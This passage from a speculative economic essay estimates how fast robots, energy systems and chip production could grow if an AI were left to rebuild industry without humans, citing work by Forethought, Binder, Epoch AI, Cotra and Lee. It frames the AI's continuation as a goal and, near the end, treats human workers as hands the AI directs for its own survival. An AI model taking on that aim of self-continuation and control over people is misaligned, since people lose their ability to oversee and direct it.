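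The model also uses headcount as a measure of skill. A fleet of 250,000 robots that cannot wire a motor could not run a chip industry, but a better robot policy could raise *b* across the whole fleet in a day without adding robots. Human headcount is misleading for a different reason, because a newborn counts as a survivor immediately but needs about two decades to become an electrician.

### How many robots a robot can build

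Nobody has measured *b*, but some published work allows rough estimates. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that the group calls rough, examines how quickly the number of robots could double if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

Forethought's first method compares the value of what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. The output is worth about half as much, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought expects better management by AI to cut this time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

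The second method calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much by working day and night, and double that if it matched the most productive workers, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years, because a fast-growing fleet would have to build factories instead of renting space in old ones. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

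Before those adjustments, the second method gives a *b* of 2.4, since $240,000 buys 2.4 robots, which is close to the successful case. But if the robots work day and night and are only 30% to 50% as productive as an ordinary worker, as UBTech said of its humanoid, each does $36,000 to $60,000 worth of work a year. That gives a *b* of 0.36 to 0.6, and a fleet of robots that last one year would shrink until none were left. If robots cost $30,000 each, the same productivity gives a *b* of 1.2 to 2. The result therefore depends heavily on the robots' productivity and price. Today's prices also depend on specialised suppliers who each serve many customers, and a small fleet would do the same work less efficiently.

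Figures from a real factory are just as hard to interpret. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) describes RoboFab, a factory for humanoid robots that plans to employ 500 people and make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think 6,000 is more realistic, which would be 12 robots per worker each year. But those workers mainly assemble parts made by others. If each assembler depended on the full-time work of 11 people elsewhere, *b* would fall to 1.

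Some of that outside work would be making reducers, the precise gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's present output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. An AI short of parts would find reducers much easier to make than chips, because reducers need precision in micrometres, not nanometres, and no clean room.

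The same authors estimate that humanoid robot output was doubling every six months up to 2025. They consider the trend unreliable because it starts from such a small number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and factory workers run the expansion, so their doubling times apply to a world that still has people.

### An economy that copies itself

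Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate for a whole economy. In the first part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He asked how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. The fastest steady growth rate, *λ*, satisfies

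*x* = (*A* + *D* + *λB*)*x*,

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* covers the goods they use up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment each industry needs per unit of output. A small *B* allows fast growth, because an industry can then expand without much new machinery.

Binder found that output could double in nine months to 1.2 years, after allowing for the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gave each industry its own delays and got a similar result, a growth rate of about 0.68 a year. Raw materials made little difference. When Binder doubled the equipment that mines and oil wells need, the growth rate fell only from 0.79 to about 0.70 a year.

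Part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how soon a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce that energy, so an economy that depends on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth per day.

Binder designed a system to make that time as short as possible. Its panels are a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin. Batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. Everything needs to last only one year, because a fast-growing economy would soon have far more new panels than old ones.

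With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, whereas today's silicon panels take about a year. Binder found that the system could double about every 16 days, including the factories and the delays in building them. His other designs took between about ten days and a month to double, even with long transport delays. But manufacturers do not yet make these perovskite panels on a large scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

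Energy would not limit the first 10,000 robots, since one solar farm built from leftover panels could run them. Binder cautions that robots and silicon chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels and may limit growth more. The power system's 16-day doubling time is therefore weak evidence of how soon the robots would double.

Calculations like this are rare. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how hard it would be to build particular technologies. Epoch AI wants researchers to pick one technology, state their assumptions about AI, and estimate the time or resources needed to build it. It could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

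Epoch AI also warns that growth rates in biology are weak evidence by themselves. This applies to Forethought's suggestion that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, which rests partly on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. Epoch AI admits that it chose its own examples of successful engineering forecasts, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculations for space rockets, because they turned out well. Even so, a similar study of how 10,000 robots might restart an old chip factory would be very useful. It could replace the guess of ten years' practice with a list of jobs and how long each takes.

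### Why the start would be different

Forethought and Binder both assume that capable robot labour is abundant. In Binder's calculation, labour is almost free, and growth depends on how quickly machines and buildings can be used to produce more machines and buildings. In the reference case, robots are scarce at first. The 10,000 robots have more machines than they could ever run, so another lathe would add almost nothing to output, while another robot that could use a lathe would add a good deal. Binder's yearly doubling could apply only much later, once there were enough robots to make machines scarce.

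He does describe a beginning in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but it is one with people. The human economy supplies the first robot factories with machinery, materials and power. If the robot industry has capital *k*, grows at a rate *g* and receives outside investment of *I* a year, then after *t* years

*k* = (*I*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Binder found that even if investors gave robotic industry only 0.1% of the economy's output, total production would still double in about 12 years. In the reference case, this investment, *I*, is zero because the old economy no longer makes anything. The robots instead have a large leftover stock that won't be replenished.

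In the more realistic version of Binder's model, which tracks each industry separately, energy output doubles in about four years and again in about two more. Converting old buildings and machines to new uses speeds this up by a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and because much of the stock is housing and other property that is little use for making machines. Only the second reason would apply in a world without people, so reuse should help the AI more than it helps the economy in the model.

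*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that even if robots could not do one task in every 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people could leave the other 19 tasks and concentrate on that one. Without people, a single necessary task that robots could not do would stop production at once.

A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chip production could well be the main obstacle to doubling, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chipmaking accounts for a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow construction. He acknowledged that the tables might hide the problem inside a broader industry. He also said he had assumed the research on AI and robots was complete, and that growth could slow considerably if AI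 needed 1,000 times as much computing as he supposed.

His reply is reasonable for an economy that already makes chips. But an industry's share of the equipment measures the cost of expanding that industry, which can be low even if nobody could restart it from nothing. The input-output tables describe factories with trained staff and working suppliers, so they don't include the work of relearning how to run a factory.

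A note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, makes the broader criticism that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. In the reference case, whether such growth is even possible depends on whether the robots can reach the point where Binder's calculations begin.

### When self-sufficient AI might exist

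Forecasts of self-sufficient AI vary widely. In her January 2026 post, Cotra thought it might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everybody in early 2036, the AI systems left behind could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. He admitted that much of this was intuition from years of reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had written that the small pavement robots delivering lunch at a university seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still had not become common. Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating physical work and software at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent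 in general. She also considers it possible that a very intelligent AI could do without ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

These forecasts estimate when AI will become self-sufficient, not how fast it would rebuild. Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it, would already have running mines, power plants and chip factories when people vanished, so it wouldn't need to restart them. The AI in the reference case has only idle facilities. It would become self-sufficient once it could replace its own chips and robots, and the model's deadline is how long it has to reach that point. Even if Cotra is right about 2036, an AI stranded in 2030 could still fail to reach it in time.

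Lee and Forethought may disagree less about how fast the number of robots would grow than about when that growth would start. Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is close to Forethought's estimate. But Lee was describing growth in an economy full of people, and he doubts that the prototype will exist soon.

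### AI minds with human hands

Cotra and Lee also discussed a mixed case, in which the AI does the thinking and people do physical work that robots cannot. The workers wear cameras and earpieces so the AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. No worker would need to know how a chip factory works. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

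Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. Cotra first suggested a thousand, then explained that she meant millions of robots, with perhaps only thousands of people to do the jobs the robots didn't do. Lee thought thousands would still be too few because those jobs would be so widely scattered.

Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before factories become fully robotic. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving enough office workers into manual jobs to double the workforce. (The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down.) It bases the first two figures partly on the gap between average and excellent workers and firms today. That gap is an uncertain guide to what instructions through an earpiece could achieve, because some of the best workers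 are more skilled with their hands. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, AI advice made no measurable difference to the main result, although that AI could not watch the novices work.

This arrangement would give the survivors much of what a small population lacks. An AI could teach every apprentice and preserve knowledge of rare trades that no living person practised. It would not need a policy for controlling robots, and it could ask people to replace its fans and power supplies. Its chips would still wear out, and the colony would then lose its adviser, but the workers could still farm and make repairs. The human population would still grow at only a few per cent a year.

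Even a few people could be extremely valuable to the AI. It can copy its knowledge and, as long as it has chips, run more minds, but it cannot copy a human hand that can feel a bolt starting to tear. If robots could do 99% of the work and people did the rest, working at the same speed and for the same hours as the robots, about 100 people would be enough for 10,000 robots. That assumes the people could always be where the work was. Each person would have to cover two plants if there were 200, and 50 if there were 5,000, some perhaps on different continents.
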